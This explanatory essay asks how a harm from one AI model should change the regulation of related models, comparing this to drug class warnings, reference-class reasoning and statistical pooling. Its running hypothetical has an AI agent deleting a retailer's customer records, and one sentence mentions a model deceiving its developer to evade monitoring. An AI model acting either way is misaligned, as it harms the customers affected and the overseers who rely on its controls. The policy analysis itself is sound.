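# When harms from one AI model should change how similar models are regulated

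## The question and the terms it needs

When an artificial intelligence (AI) model causes harm, its regulator has to decide what to do about that model and about others that resemble it. Several governments now require developers to report serious harms from AI, but each report concerns one model and does little to establish which other models have the same fault.

In a hypothetical case, model A works for a retailer as an agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. While clearing out old files, it deletes the retailer's customer records, and people lose refunds they were owed. Three other models are on the market. Model B comes from the same developer as A, which trained it from scratch on different data. Model C comes from a smaller company, which took the same base model as A (the product of the first, general stage of training) and trained it further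 for its own customers. Model D comes from a rival developer and has a different base model, but it scores about as well as A on tests of office work and programming. None of the three is known to have wrongly deleted anything. Which of these models should the regulator act on, and how?

The answer depends on why A deleted the records. If the developer taught A to skip checks by rewarding it for finishing quickly, B is the concern, because the same staff may well have trained it the same way. If A picked up the habit in the first stage of training, C probably has it too. If any model that can work alone for hours will eventually delete something it should have kept, D is as suspect as the others. If the retailer had switched off the step where an employee confirms deletions, the problem will continue with whichever model it installs next. In the first days after a harm, a regulator will seldom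 know which of these causes was responsible.

### How developers make a model

A fault can enter at any stage of making a model, and B, C and D share different stages with A. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages.

A model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple, connected processing units. Its architecture is the kinds of layers it has and how they connect. Most leading models now use the same architecture, the transformer, which has a mechanism for picking out the most relevant parts of an input, such as the words that matter most to a sentence's meaning. Each connection in the network has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. The weights store what the model has learned, so two models with the same architecture but different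 weights can behave quite differently.

Developers first collect training data from across the internet and filter out duplicates and some of the harmful material. They then train the network on billions or trillions of examples, a stage called pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is the base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company like the maker of C has good reason to start from another developer's base model.

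Developers train the base model further to prepare it for use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on examples from one field, such as a large collection of X-ray images. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the others, based on people's preferences or on automatic checks, such as whether code runs correctly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computing when the model is used, and less from larger base models. A and C may therefore have less in common than two models from the same base would have had a few years ago.

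Distillation makes it harder to tell which models are related. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. The student can resemble the teacher without having any of its weights. If D's developer had trained it partly on A's answers, D would be a relative of A, but an outsider might be unable to tell.

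Finally, the developer puts safeguards around the model: monitors, filters that block harmful requests and answers, and limits on who may use the model and for what. It may also add software that lets the model plan and use tools. None of this changes the weights. A good filter can keep a fault in the weights from ever showing, and two otherwise unrelated models can both cause harm if they share a bad one.

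### Model, version and product

Someone harmed by an AI model often knows only the name of the product that uses it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and content filters.

Two products can also share one set of weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The current pair, which the company released in November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), works the same way. Suppose a customer used Mythos to break into a hospital's network. Fable would have the same ability, since the weights are identical, but whether a Fable user could use it would depend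 on the safeguards.

One model name can also cover more than one set of weights. At its launch, Fable 5 passed queries on some sensitive topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. A harmful answer delivered through Fable 5 could therefore have come from Opus 4.8, and a regulator that attributed it to Fable 5 would be examining the wrong weights. Developers also keep training models after release, so the weights behind a name in December may differ from those that caused a harm in March.

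A product name may cover several model versions, so the useful unit is the version, meaning one specific set of weights with its settings and safeguards. A regulator asking whether C has A's fault needs to know which version of A caused the harm and which version of C people are using now.

### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI model's behavior or use caused harm. This includes cases where the model did exactly what a person asked and the person meant harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the retailer had kept a backup, A's deletion would have been a near miss.

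Sources differ on whether an AI incident requires actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. It classes near misses as "AI hazards". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents and calls the rest "harm events". Laws differ too. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has happened. California's SB 53 also covers some events that only raise the risk of catastrophe, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

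This matters because near misses may be the first evidence that a second model has the fault. Suppose A's fault leads to real damage once in several million tasks. A regulator that hears only of damage will see one event for A and none for B, C or D, which is little evidence that those models lack the fault. Near misses are far more common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm, and another estimate that puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harm events. They apply such proportions to AI only conditionally, and nobody yet has the data to check them. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require investigation of near misses on a no-blame principle. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of near-miss surveillance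 for AI.

They also leave open whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes in many separate deployments. The count can be misleading as evidence about other models. Ten deletions by model A at ten retailers provide a lot of evidence about A, but hardly more about D than the first few did.

### What "regulate differently" can mean

If a regulator decides that A's harm is relevant to other models, it still has to choose what to do about them. There are six main responses, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

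| Response | What the developer of the other model must do | Cost if that model has no such fault |
|---|---|---|
| Notify other developers | Nothing, though it now knows of A's fault | A little staff time |
| Require a look-back | Search its own records for the harm that A's developer reported | Staff time, and some intrusion on users' privacy |
| Require a new test | Try to reproduce the fault and report the result | The price of testing, perhaps a late release |
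| Require a warning | Tell users about the risk | Needless worry, and users who stop reading warnings |
| Restrict use | Keep the model from certain tasks, customers or countries | Lost sales, and lost benefit in those uses |
| Withdraw | Take the model off the market | The whole benefit of the model |

"Regulate differently" can mean any of them. Two people may agree that C probably has A's fault but disagree about how to respond, if one wants to send C's developer a letter and the other wants C off the market. The order is not strict, since a demanding test can cost a small company more than a mild warning would.

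A look-back depends on the records a developer keeps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A developer that searched only its automatic alerts could miss such incidents and wrongly conclude that none had occurred.

There is already a precedent for restricting AI models. In June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over national security concerns. The restrictions covered both the product with the full safeguards and the one without them. *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (The News International, 2026) reported that the suspension lasted more than two weeks, most of the three weeks after the launch. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable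 5 export restrictions*).

Withdrawal may be impossible when a developer has published a model's weights, as some do, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. If the maker of C had published its weights, a regulator could stop the company from offering C, but people who already had copies could keep running it and could remove its safeguards.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can wrongly assume that other models share model A's harm, which is a false generalization, or fail to recognize that they do share it, which is a missed signal.

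The two possible mistakes harm different people. If the regulator restricts D, and D was never prone to deleting files, D's developer loses business and its customers lose a tool that worked. Some of them will move to a worse one, possibly with faults of its own. Most of this loss goes unnoticed, because nobody reports the work that a sound model would have done. If the regulator leaves C alone and C does have the fault, the harm falls on the next retailer's customers, who never chose C and have probably never heard of it. C's developer may have to pay damages or may lose reputation, but only after those customers have been harmed.

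Developers therefore complain mostly about the first error, and victims about the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a broader version of this problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may turn out useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive proof leaves people exposed. How bad each error is depends on the response, since a mistaken notification wastes a few hours while a mistaken withdrawal can put a company out of business.

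### Why drugs are the comparison

Medicines are grouped into classes of drugs that have similar chemistry or act on the body in similar ways. When one drug causes harm, its regulator has to ask whether the harm is a class effect, meaning one that drugs in the class share because of those similarities. In the United States, this question often leads to a boxed warning, a prominent notice that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reserves for a drug's most serious risks, as a University of Connecticut course for pharmacists explains (UConn, 2026). Most boxed warnings apply to entire classes, according to Cleveland Clinic's *What does it mean if my medication has a black box warning*.

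Many of a drug's harms come to light only after it is on sale, as happens with AI models. In 2007 the FDA reviewed reports on the thiazolidinediones, a class of diabetes drugs, and found cases of rapid weight gain and swelling, which are warning signs of heart failure. It then required a boxed warning on every drug in the class, according to *Drug class gets stronger warning of heart risk* (Drug Topics, 2007). The parallel is limited because a developer can change a model's weights and keep the name, whereas a drug's active ingredient stays the same.

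Drug regulation is useful here mainly for its long record of decisions that later evidence can confirm or overturn. The FDA's decisions in 2020 alone show a range of responses. The agency required a boxed warning on the asthma and allergy drug montelukast and advised doctors to restrict its use for allergies. It cautioned against giving hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 outside hospitals and clinical trials. In August it removed a boxed warning about amputations from the diabetes drug canagliflozin. In September it ordered a uniform warning for all benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, because the existing labels did not adequately warn of the dangers (Oakes, 2020, *FDA updates benzodiazepine boxed warning*).

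## How a harm in one product becomes evidence about another

To judge whether model C might wrongly delete a customer's records, a regulator could look at how often similar models have done so. But C resembles different models in different ways. Suppose 40% of models built on the same base as A have the fault, while only 5% of office agents do. C belongs to both groups, and both figures could be correct.

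### The reference class problem

In philosophy, a reference class is the group whose record someone uses to judge a new case. Every case belongs to many such groups, often with different rates of the outcome in question, and nobody has found a general rule for picking the right one. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, trace this "reference class problem" to the English logician John Venn (1866) and the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach.

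Venn imagined an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of moving to Madeira. In Venn's made-up figures, living there harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. The man belongs to both groups, so the two figures support opposite choices. Venn thought most people would follow the figure for tuberculosis, because a man's lungs have more to do with his health than his birthplace does. That seems sensible, but it relies on knowledge about causes that neither percentage contains.

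The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that every interpretation of probability faces some form of the reference class problem. This includes treating a probability as a degree of belief about a single case, which seems to need no group. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) uses his argument against a proposal that doctors should treat probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual patient. A doctor who does so must still decide which facts should shape the belief. An AI expert who is "30% sure" that C has A's fault has made the same kind of choice, perhaps without noticing.

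Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Venn had similarly suggested widening the class until the extra cases no longer make up for being less relevant. This advice works well for a life insurer with records on thousands of people of the same age and occupation. But for an AI regulator, the class of models that share A's base, can delete files and have similar safeguards might contain only two members, one of which is A. The advice also fails when classes overlap and neither contains the other, as with the Englishman and with C.

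Roth and Tolbert show that statistical methods work better when someone makes many predictions at once. Suppose a hospital has two computer models that predict which patients will return within 12 weeks, and the models disagree about a large number of patients. The hospital can treat those patients as a reference class and count how many came back. At least one model will be wrong about the group, and the hospital can correct it. Repeating this removes most of the large disagreements. But it can't determine the right probability for a single patient, and a regulator considering four AI models is much closer to judging a single patient than a large group.

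### Reasoning from mechanism

Venn's remark about lungs suggests instead finding out how the harm comes about in one case and whether the same thing could happen in the other. The philosopher Daniel Steel developed this idea in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, which is about extrapolation, such as concluding from experiments on rats that a chemical causes cancer in people.

Steel rejects what he calls simple induction, the assumption that a finding carries over to a related population unless someone knows of a relevant difference. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Sean Trott, a cognitive scientist who studies language models, points out that simple induction makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least. A regulator that followed it would assume that every related model nobody had examined shared A's fault.

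Comparing mechanisms has its own problem, which Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To show that a chemical's effects in rats are a good guide to its effects in people, a scientist must know that it acts similarly in both. But a scientist who already knew how it acts in people would not need to test it on rats.

Steel's solution is to learn the whole mechanism in the rat and then compare only the steps where rats and people are most likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, which causes liver cancer in rats but was not found to cause it in mice. People who had eaten it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Researchers found that all three species begin to break down aflatoxin in the same way. In the next step, mice make it harmless very efficiently, while rats and humans don't, so the rat was the better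 guide to its effect on people.

The comparison is easiest at a bottleneck, a late step that every route to the harm must pass through. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) explains that if the cause still has its effect at that step, any differences earlier in the chain didn't matter. Model A's failure has an obvious bottleneck, the command to delete the files. A tester could tell C to clear out a computer full of fake records and watch for that command, without needing to understand how C's weights led to it.

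An AI regulator has an advantage over a toxicologist, because letting C delete fake records in a test hurts nobody. A's failure still matters when C can be tested directly, because serious faults may be rare enough for those tests to miss. If C completes a run of tasks without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of tasks, at 95% confidence. Showing that C fails less than once in a million tasks would therefore take about three million tasks without a failure. If the tester knows the conditions under which A failed, a few hundred runs under those conditions may be enough to expose the same fault in C.

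Reasoning from mechanism has a poor record in medicine. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, give the example of drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. Extra beats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of sudden death, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those who took either of two such drugs died of heart-rhythm problems or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on a placebo. The drugs had set off another mechanism that nobody had suspected. A bottleneck is only useful if there is no way around it, and C might destroy records by overwriting them, without issuing a delete command.

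Howick and colleagues also argue that Steel does not escape the circle, because his comparison relied on human studies that made the rat studies redundant. This seems too strong. Work on human cells could not have shown that aflatoxin gives people cancer, and the rat experiments supplied part of the missing evidence. Their account of where mechanism helps is more useful to a regulator. Benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug, did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed a number of elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have weaker livers, so doctors had reason to suspect the danger in advance. Reasoning about mechanism justified caution about benoxaprofen, even though it had been a poor basis for confidence in the heart drugs. Similarly, a cause that C shares with A is a good reason to examine C, but the lack of a known shared cause is a weak reason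 to clear D.

Existing records can also mislead. Khosrowi argues that predicting an effect is harder than explaining one that has already happened, because the data may contain no trace of the mechanism. If nobody in a region has ever owned a mosquito net, its health records can't show whether people there would hang the nets over their beds or fish with them. Likewise, if C's customers have never let it delete files, a look-back through its records will find no wrongful deletions, but that is no evidence that C would delete files safely.

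Little is known about how often two AI models share a mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for a simple one, a component that attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The study used four sizes of Pythia, a family of models made for research, with nine versions of each size trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The mechanism appeared in all four sizes after roughly 1,000 training steps, though somewhat earlier and more strongly in the larger ones. Its position inside the network varied much more. An inspector who looked in the same place in each model could therefore miss it, and would be more likely to find it by testing for what it does. These were small models and the mechanism is useful to almost any language model, so the result may not extend to a harmful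 behavior that one developer trained in by accident.

Even a successful comparison of mechanisms establishes less than a regulator needs. *Comparative process tracing*, Russo's (2009) review of Steel's book, sets out the formal version of Steel's argument. Its conclusion is that the cause promotes the harm in the new population, provided that the mechanism works without interruption in at least some members. This would show that C can fail as A did, but not how likely C is to have the fault or how often it would fail.

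### The chance of a shared cause

A simple formula turns a judgement about causes into a probability. Let s be the probability that A's fault lies in something that B shares, and let b be the probability that B would have the fault anyway. If the cause is shared, B has the fault. If it isn't, which has probability 1 − s, B has the fault only with its ordinary probability b. Adding the two gives:

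P(B has the fault) = s + (1 − s)b

With s = 0.3 and b = 0.05, learning of A's failure raises the probability for B from 5% to 33.5% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335). Almost all of that comes from s. Doubling b to 0.10 would raise the result only to 37%, while doubling s to 0.6 would raise it to 62%. The regulator's time is therefore better spent finding out why A failed than estimating how common such faults are in general.

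The value of s differs between models because each shares different things with A. The probabilities in this table are made up, but they show how a regulator could work out s for B, C and D from a single list of possible causes.

| Possible cause of A's failure | Probability | Models that share it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer rewarded A for finishing quickly | 0.20 | B |
| A picked up the habit in pre-training | 0.35 | C |
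| Any model that can work alone for hours will do this | 0.10 | B, C and D |
| The retailer had switched off the confirmation step | 0.35 | None |

For each model, s is the total probability of the causes it shares, so it is 0.30 for B, 0.45 for C and 0.10 for D. With b at 0.05 for all three, the probability of the fault is about 34% for B, 48% for C and 15% for D. Suppose the retailer then finds from its logs that the confirmation step was on. That rules out the last cause and raises the probabilities of the others in proportion. The probability of the fault rises to about 49% for B, 71% for C and 20% for D, although nobody has tested any of the three.

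The formula assumes that a shared cause always produces the fault, and often it won't. B's developer may have given B the same reward for speed but also trained it on many examples of careful checking. If a shared cause produces the fault only with probability t, then s × t takes the place of s:

P(B has the fault) = st + (1 − st)b

In the original example, setting t to 0.5 lowers the result from 0.335 to about 0.19. Setting it to 0.1 lowers the result to about 0.08, only slightly above the regulator's starting value of 0.05. A regulator that is confident about the cause but has no idea what t is therefore knows little about B.

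Testing B directly would change the probability again. Suppose a test catches the fault in 80% of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. If B passes, the probability that it has the fault falls from 33.5% to about 9%. That is still nearly twice the original 5%, because the test can miss the fault and there was good reason to expect it before the test.

### Pulling an estimate toward the class average

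So far, this section has assumed that a model either has the fault or doesn't. But most agents probably delete something they should have kept once in a while, and the regulator wants to know how often. Judging each model only on its own record would leave the regulator with little evidence about new models, while assigning the same rate to every model in a class would hide a model that is worse than the others.

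Statisticians use a compromise called partial pooling. It comes from a hierarchical model, a statistical model in which each member of a class has its own true rate and those rates vary around a class average. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto illustrate it with measurements from Minnesota counties. One county has only two measurements, so a sensible estimate for it relies heavily on what counties in general look like. With 30 measurements, the county's own data would count for much more, and with none, the estimate would be the overall average.

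The estimate for each member is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (its own rate) + (1 − w) × (class average), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + v)

Here τ (tau) is the between-member spread, the standard deviation of the true rates across the class. The quantity v measures how far chance alone might have moved the member's own rate, and it shrinks as data accumulate. When the spread is small or the member has little data, w is close to 0 and the estimate moves most of the way to the class average.

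Suppose the class average is 4 wrongful deletions per 10,000 tasks, and C has made 10 in its first 10,000. Chance alone moves a count of 10 by about 3 in either direction, so v is about 3², or 9. If C later reaches 40 deletions in 40,000 tasks, its rate is the same but v falls to about 2.25.

| Between-member spread (τ) | Estimate for C after 10,000 tasks | Estimate for C after 40,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
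| 1 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| 9 | 9.4 | 9.8 |

After 10,000 tasks C's record is the same in every row, yet the estimate ranges from barely above average to more than twice the average, depending entirely on the spread. (Real analyses often use logarithms or odds, since a rate can't fall below zero.)

Drug safety statisticians have used such models for more than two decades, at first to compare the side effects of a single drug. A clinical trial may record a hundred kinds of side effect, and a few will be more common among patients on the drug by chance. In 2004 Scott Berry and Donald Berry published a three-level model that groups side effects by body system and body systems within the trial. The model moves the estimate for each side effect toward the average for its body system, so a rise in nausea counts for more if vomiting and diarrhea rose too than if it rose alone. Xia, Ma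 and Carlin, in *Bayesian hierarchical modeling for detecting safety signals in clinical trials*, extended the method to rates that account for how long each patient was in the study. Applying the method to AI would require a similar adjustment, because one AI model may do a thousand times as many tasks as another. Later work also pools several trials of the same drug, because a harm may be too rare to show up in any one of them.

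The same arithmetic works for a class of drugs, with drugs in place of side effects and the class in place of the body system. The estimate for a new drug with few patients starts near the class average and moves away from it as the drug's own data come in. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2008) find in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that pooling improves estimates most when the groups differ little. Pooling can mislead when one member really is different. If a class contains nine safe drugs and one dangerous new one, pooling will make the dangerous drug look safer than its own data suggest until enough patients have taken it.

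### Why one incident cannot reveal the spread

When A fails, the regulator usually doesn't know the class average either. Suppose its best guess beforehand was 4 wrongful deletions per 10,000 tasks, with an uncertainty of about 3 either way, and A then makes 10 in 10,000. B has no record yet. The estimate for B should rise, because A's result suggests that the class average is higher than the regulator thought. The rise equals A's excess over the guess, multiplied by a fraction:

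u² ÷ (u² + τ² + v)

In this formula, u is the uncertainty about the class average, and v now refers to A's record. The numerator contains only u² because the class average is the only part of A's result that also applies to B. The rest of A's excess may be peculiar to A or due to bad luck. The estimate for B rises from 4 to 6.8 if the spread is 1, to 6 if it is 3, and to only 4.5 if it is 9.

The regulator can't learn from A's incident which of these spreads is right. A's rate could be high because the whole class is bad or because A is an exception in a good class. Even with enough data to know A's true rate exactly (v = 0), the regulator's estimate for B would still be anywhere from 4.6 to 9.4, depending on the spread. Measuring how much members differ requires data on at least two of them, and preferably many more. According to Stan's *Multilevel regression and poststratification*, a guide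 to a program for fitting such models, the models can be hard to fit with few groups unless one makes strong assumptions about the spread.

The regulator therefore has to get the spread from something other than A's incident, such as the record of other harms. If earlier faults in one model usually turned up in others from the same developer, the regulator has grounds to assume a small spread within developers. But it would have to decide which earlier faults are comparable with a wrongful deletion, which is the reference class problem again.

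Testing several models on the same tasks gives more direct evidence. Suppose five models each do the same 10,000 tasks and make 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 wrongful deletions, an average of 4.4. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large, so there is no sign that the models really differ, and a harm in one is a good reason to worry about the rest. If the counts were 0, 1, 1, 2 and 18, the average would still be 4.4, but the spread would be about 7. One model would account for 18 of the 22 deletions, and a warning about all five would wrongly extend its problem to the other four.

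Testing one more model can also help. In the table of causes above, D had a 15% chance of having the fault. If a test shows that B has it, the fault looks less peculiar to A. It becomes about three times as likely that any capable model will have the fault, and D's chance rises to about 33%, even though its developer has changed nothing.

The remaining source is knowledge of the mechanism. If investigators trace A's fault to the base model, they can expect a small spread among models built on that base, including C, but have little reason to expect the same rate in D. If they can't find the cause, the regulator still has to make an assumption about the spread. It assumes a small spread if it extends A's harm to the whole class, and a large one if it treats A as an isolated case.

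## What drug regulators mean by a class effect

When a medicine turns out to be dangerous, drug regulators have to make an assumption about which other drugs might cause the same harm, and they usually start with those in the same class. They can't tell from the class alone whether those drugs cause it, or how often.

### Three ways to draw a class

The US label for a prescription drug must name the drug's established class, if it has one. The FDA's *Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2009) explains how companies and reviewers should choose the name. It defines a pharmacologic class as a group of drugs that share scientifically documented properties, which can be any of three kinds.

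| Property | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism of action | What the drug does at a receptor, membrane or tissue | Beta blockers, which block receptors that adrenaline acts on |
| Physiologic effect | What the drug does to an organ or the whole body | Loop diuretics, which make the kidneys pass more water |
| Chemical structure | How the molecule is built | Benzodiazepines |

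Most drugs fit more than one class, so the FDA considers whether a class is scientifically valid and clinically meaningful. A class is scientifically valid if evidence, not just theory, shows that the drug belongs to it, and if the class is relevant and specific to the condition the drug treats. It is clinically meaningful if its name helps doctors understand what the drug does for that condition or anticipate the drug's unwanted effects.

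The FDA's worked examples show how much judgement this takes. For one sedative, the FDA chooses the chemical name "benzodiazepine" because doctors already know what to expect from such drugs. For a common type of painkiller, all three properties qualify, and the FDA chooses "nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug" (NSAID) because it is the most widely used term. One drug that helps smokers quit has an unknown mechanism and a chemical name that would mean nothing to most doctors, so its label gives no class.

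A drug can also belong to different classes for different uses. For example, one drug is an antidote when doctors give it for acetaminophen poisoning and a mucolytic, which loosens mucus, when they give it for lung disease. The FDA's current staff manual, *Determining the Established Pharmacologic Class for Use in the Highlights* (2025), keeps both tests. It also has reviewers index other attributes, such as whether a drug blocks an enzyme, because these may reveal dangerous interactions even if they are unrelated to how the drug treats the illness.

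The class on the label therefore mainly reflects what a drug is for, and a particular harm may come from a property that doesn't define the class. The FDA handles this by classifying the same drug in several ways. An AI regulator could likewise group the same model differently for different faults.

### Classes by medical use

Regulators also group drugs by the illness they treat, although the FDA's definition doesn't include this grouping. *Class Labeling*, a set of conference slides by Potkin and Romano, gives antidepressants, antipsychotics and anti-epileptic drugs as examples. Antidepressants differ in structure and mechanism, but they all treat depression.

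Such a class makes sense if the harm depends on who takes the drug. If depressed teenagers are at risk when any treatment begins to change their mood, the illness matters more than the drug's chemistry. But if one antidepressant damages the liver because of how the body breaks it down, the others may not. The AI equivalent is a class such as "agents that manage business records", which includes both A and D.

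### The effect and the warning

A class effect is a fact about the drugs in a class, but not every harm they share is a class effect. If one factory contaminated three beta blockers, all three would be dangerous because of the contamination, not because they block beta receptors. A class warning is a regulator's decision to put the same warning on every drug in the class. Regulators can err by issuing a class warning when there is no class effect, which wrongly generalizes the harm, or by missing a class effect and issuing no warning.

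Drug labels are imperfect evidence about the drugs themselves, because the FDA sometimes writes one warning for a whole class. *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) found boxed warnings on 626 drugs in 250 classes and noted that drugs in the same class often have similar ones. Some of that similarity comes from these class-wide warnings. The study also excluded drugs with no boxed warning, so its data would not include a drug that had none when others in its class did.

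An earlier study did include such drugs. *Warnings for serious adverse events in drug labelling* (Panagiotou, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, 2011) started from 20 top-selling drugs of 2008, each from a different class. Ten had a boxed warning and ten did not. The researchers then compared the labels of all 176 drugs in those classes.

The study found 15 boxed warnings, across 9 of the 20 classes, that some drugs had and others in the same class lacked. For 10 of these warnings, the other drugs' labels mentioned the risk less prominently, and for 5 they left it out. The median time since the warning had first appeared on another drug in the class was 66 months. Companies or regulators had also withdrawn seven of the drugs for safety reasons, but the reason became a boxed warning on other drugs in the class in only two cases.

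Panagiotou and colleagues concluded that the FDA should be more systematic and justify such differences clearly. Their figures show that labels were inconsistent, but not how many were wrong. A gap of five and a half years could mean that patients went without a warning they needed, or that the second drug was safer and the FDA was right to wait. The same is true of the five withdrawals that led to no boxed warning elsewhere.

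In their editorial *Drug vs Class-Specific Black Box Warnings*, Dusetzina and Alexander (2011) pointed out that the FDA often has risk information on only some members of a class when it decides how widely to warn. They asked whether a warning based on one drug should extend to drugs with similar chemistry or to drugs with similar effects on the body. These two rules can put warnings on different sets of drugs.

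### What counts as evidence of a class effect

Doctors' first arguments about class effects were mainly about benefits. In the 1990s, companies used trials of older heart drugs to sell new ones in the same class. Curt Furberg, David Herrington and Bruce Psaty objected to this in a 1999 *Lancet* article, *Are drugs within a class interchangeable?* They wanted each drug to have its own evidence that it prevents outcomes such as heart attacks and deaths, because every drug has effects besides the one that defines its class.

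In *JAMA* the same year, Finlay McAlister and colleagues ranked the evidence that could show whether drugs in a class differ. The best evidence is a trial that randomly assigns patients to one drug or the other and measures outcomes that matter to them. A head-to-head trial that measures only a stand-in, such as cholesterol, is weaker. Comparing separate placebo-controlled trials of each drug is also weaker, because the patients may differ between trials. Studies without random assignment rank last.

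These standards are hard to meet for harms too rare to show up in a trial, so regulators have to rely on weaker evidence or wait for more deaths. The FDA has no fixed threshold. The Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy's *A Framework for Evaluating the Impact of Prescription Drug Postmarketing Safety Labeling* (2019) lists what it considers before changing a label:

- how serious the harm is compared with the drug's benefits
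- how large the risk is
- how strong the evidence is that the drug causes it, or that a biological mechanism connects them
- how many people use the drug
- what other treatments they could have

The second and third concern the facts about a drug, while the others concern the consequences of being wrong, which is why the FDA can reasonably warn about a class effect that it has not established. *The Black Box*, from the American advocacy group ACSH, notes that FDA guidance allows boxed warnings for harms the agency only anticipates, including class effects. So a company may need its own trial to claim a benefit, while another company's trial can be enough for the FDA to require a warning on its drug. This difference is defensible if a missing warning is likely to do more damage than a needless one, but needless warnings can also harm people. After the FDA put a boxed warning on the smoking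 drug Chantix in 2009, its use fell considerably, and the center's paper reports that use of nicotine replacements did not rise to make up for it.

### Legal powers over a class

Until 2007 the FDA could only ask companies to change their labels. According to the FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2013), negotiations often took a long time, and the agency had few ways to end them. It could start proceedings to withdraw the drug, but withdrawal would take the drug away from patients who were benefiting from it. Congress then added section 505(o)(4) to the main US drug law, which lets the FDA require a label change when it learns of a serious risk. The 2013 guidance applies this power to changes that affect a whole class of drugs.

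The FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), a draft revision, describes the procedure when several companies are involved:

1. The FDA writes to all of them on the same day and proposes new wording.
2. Each company has 30 days to submit a revised label or explain why its drug does not need one.
3. The FDA discusses the responses, normally with one closing date for everyone, so that the final wording matches.
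4. If a company still disagrees, the FDA can order it to make the change. Refusal can bring fines of up to $250,000 per violation, to a maximum of $1 million in one proceeding, and the FDA may also seize the drug.

If the FDA accepts one company's objection, it excuses that company from the warning and continues with the others. A class warning under this procedure is therefore a presumption that each company can try to rebut. However, a company that doesn't already have a large safety trial can't run one in the 30 days it has to object.

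The FDA rarely orders safety labeling changes, and its *Safety Labeling Change Orders* lists only three orders between the start of 2022 and March 2026. Some earlier orders clearly concerned drug classes. On one day in November 2010, the agency sent six orders to makers of three related muscle relaxants. On one day in December 2016, it sent six that covered both opioids and benzodiazepines. The list leaves out companies that agreed to a change without an order, so it greatly understates how often the FDA changes the labels of a class. *With New Power, New Problems*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, called label changes across large classes one of the agency's biggest headaches.

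Under Article 31 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) can formally review "a range of medicinal products or a therapeutic class" in a procedure called a referral. National regulators, the European Commission or the companies can start a referral over a safety concern, as EMA's *Questions and answers* explains. A faster procedure for urgent cases also applies to classes, according to EMA's *Referral procedures*. It can lead to a lower recommended dose, a ban on certain uses or the suspension of a drug's authorisation. In the US, Section 505(o)(4) covers only changes to a drug's label, so the FDA needs other powers to take a drug off the market.

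Neither system tells a regulator when a harm belongs to the class. Three groups of drugs show how differently that question can turn out.

### Statins: the same harm at very different rates

Statins lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme that the body uses to make it. They can all damage muscle, and in rare cases the muscle breaks down so quickly that the debris makes the kidneys fail. Doctors call this breakdown rhabdomyolysis. The FDA approved Bayer's statin, cerivastatin, in 1997. Bayer strengthened the label's warning about muscle damage in 2001. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer guide to drug safety, reports that Bayer withdrew the drug four months later.

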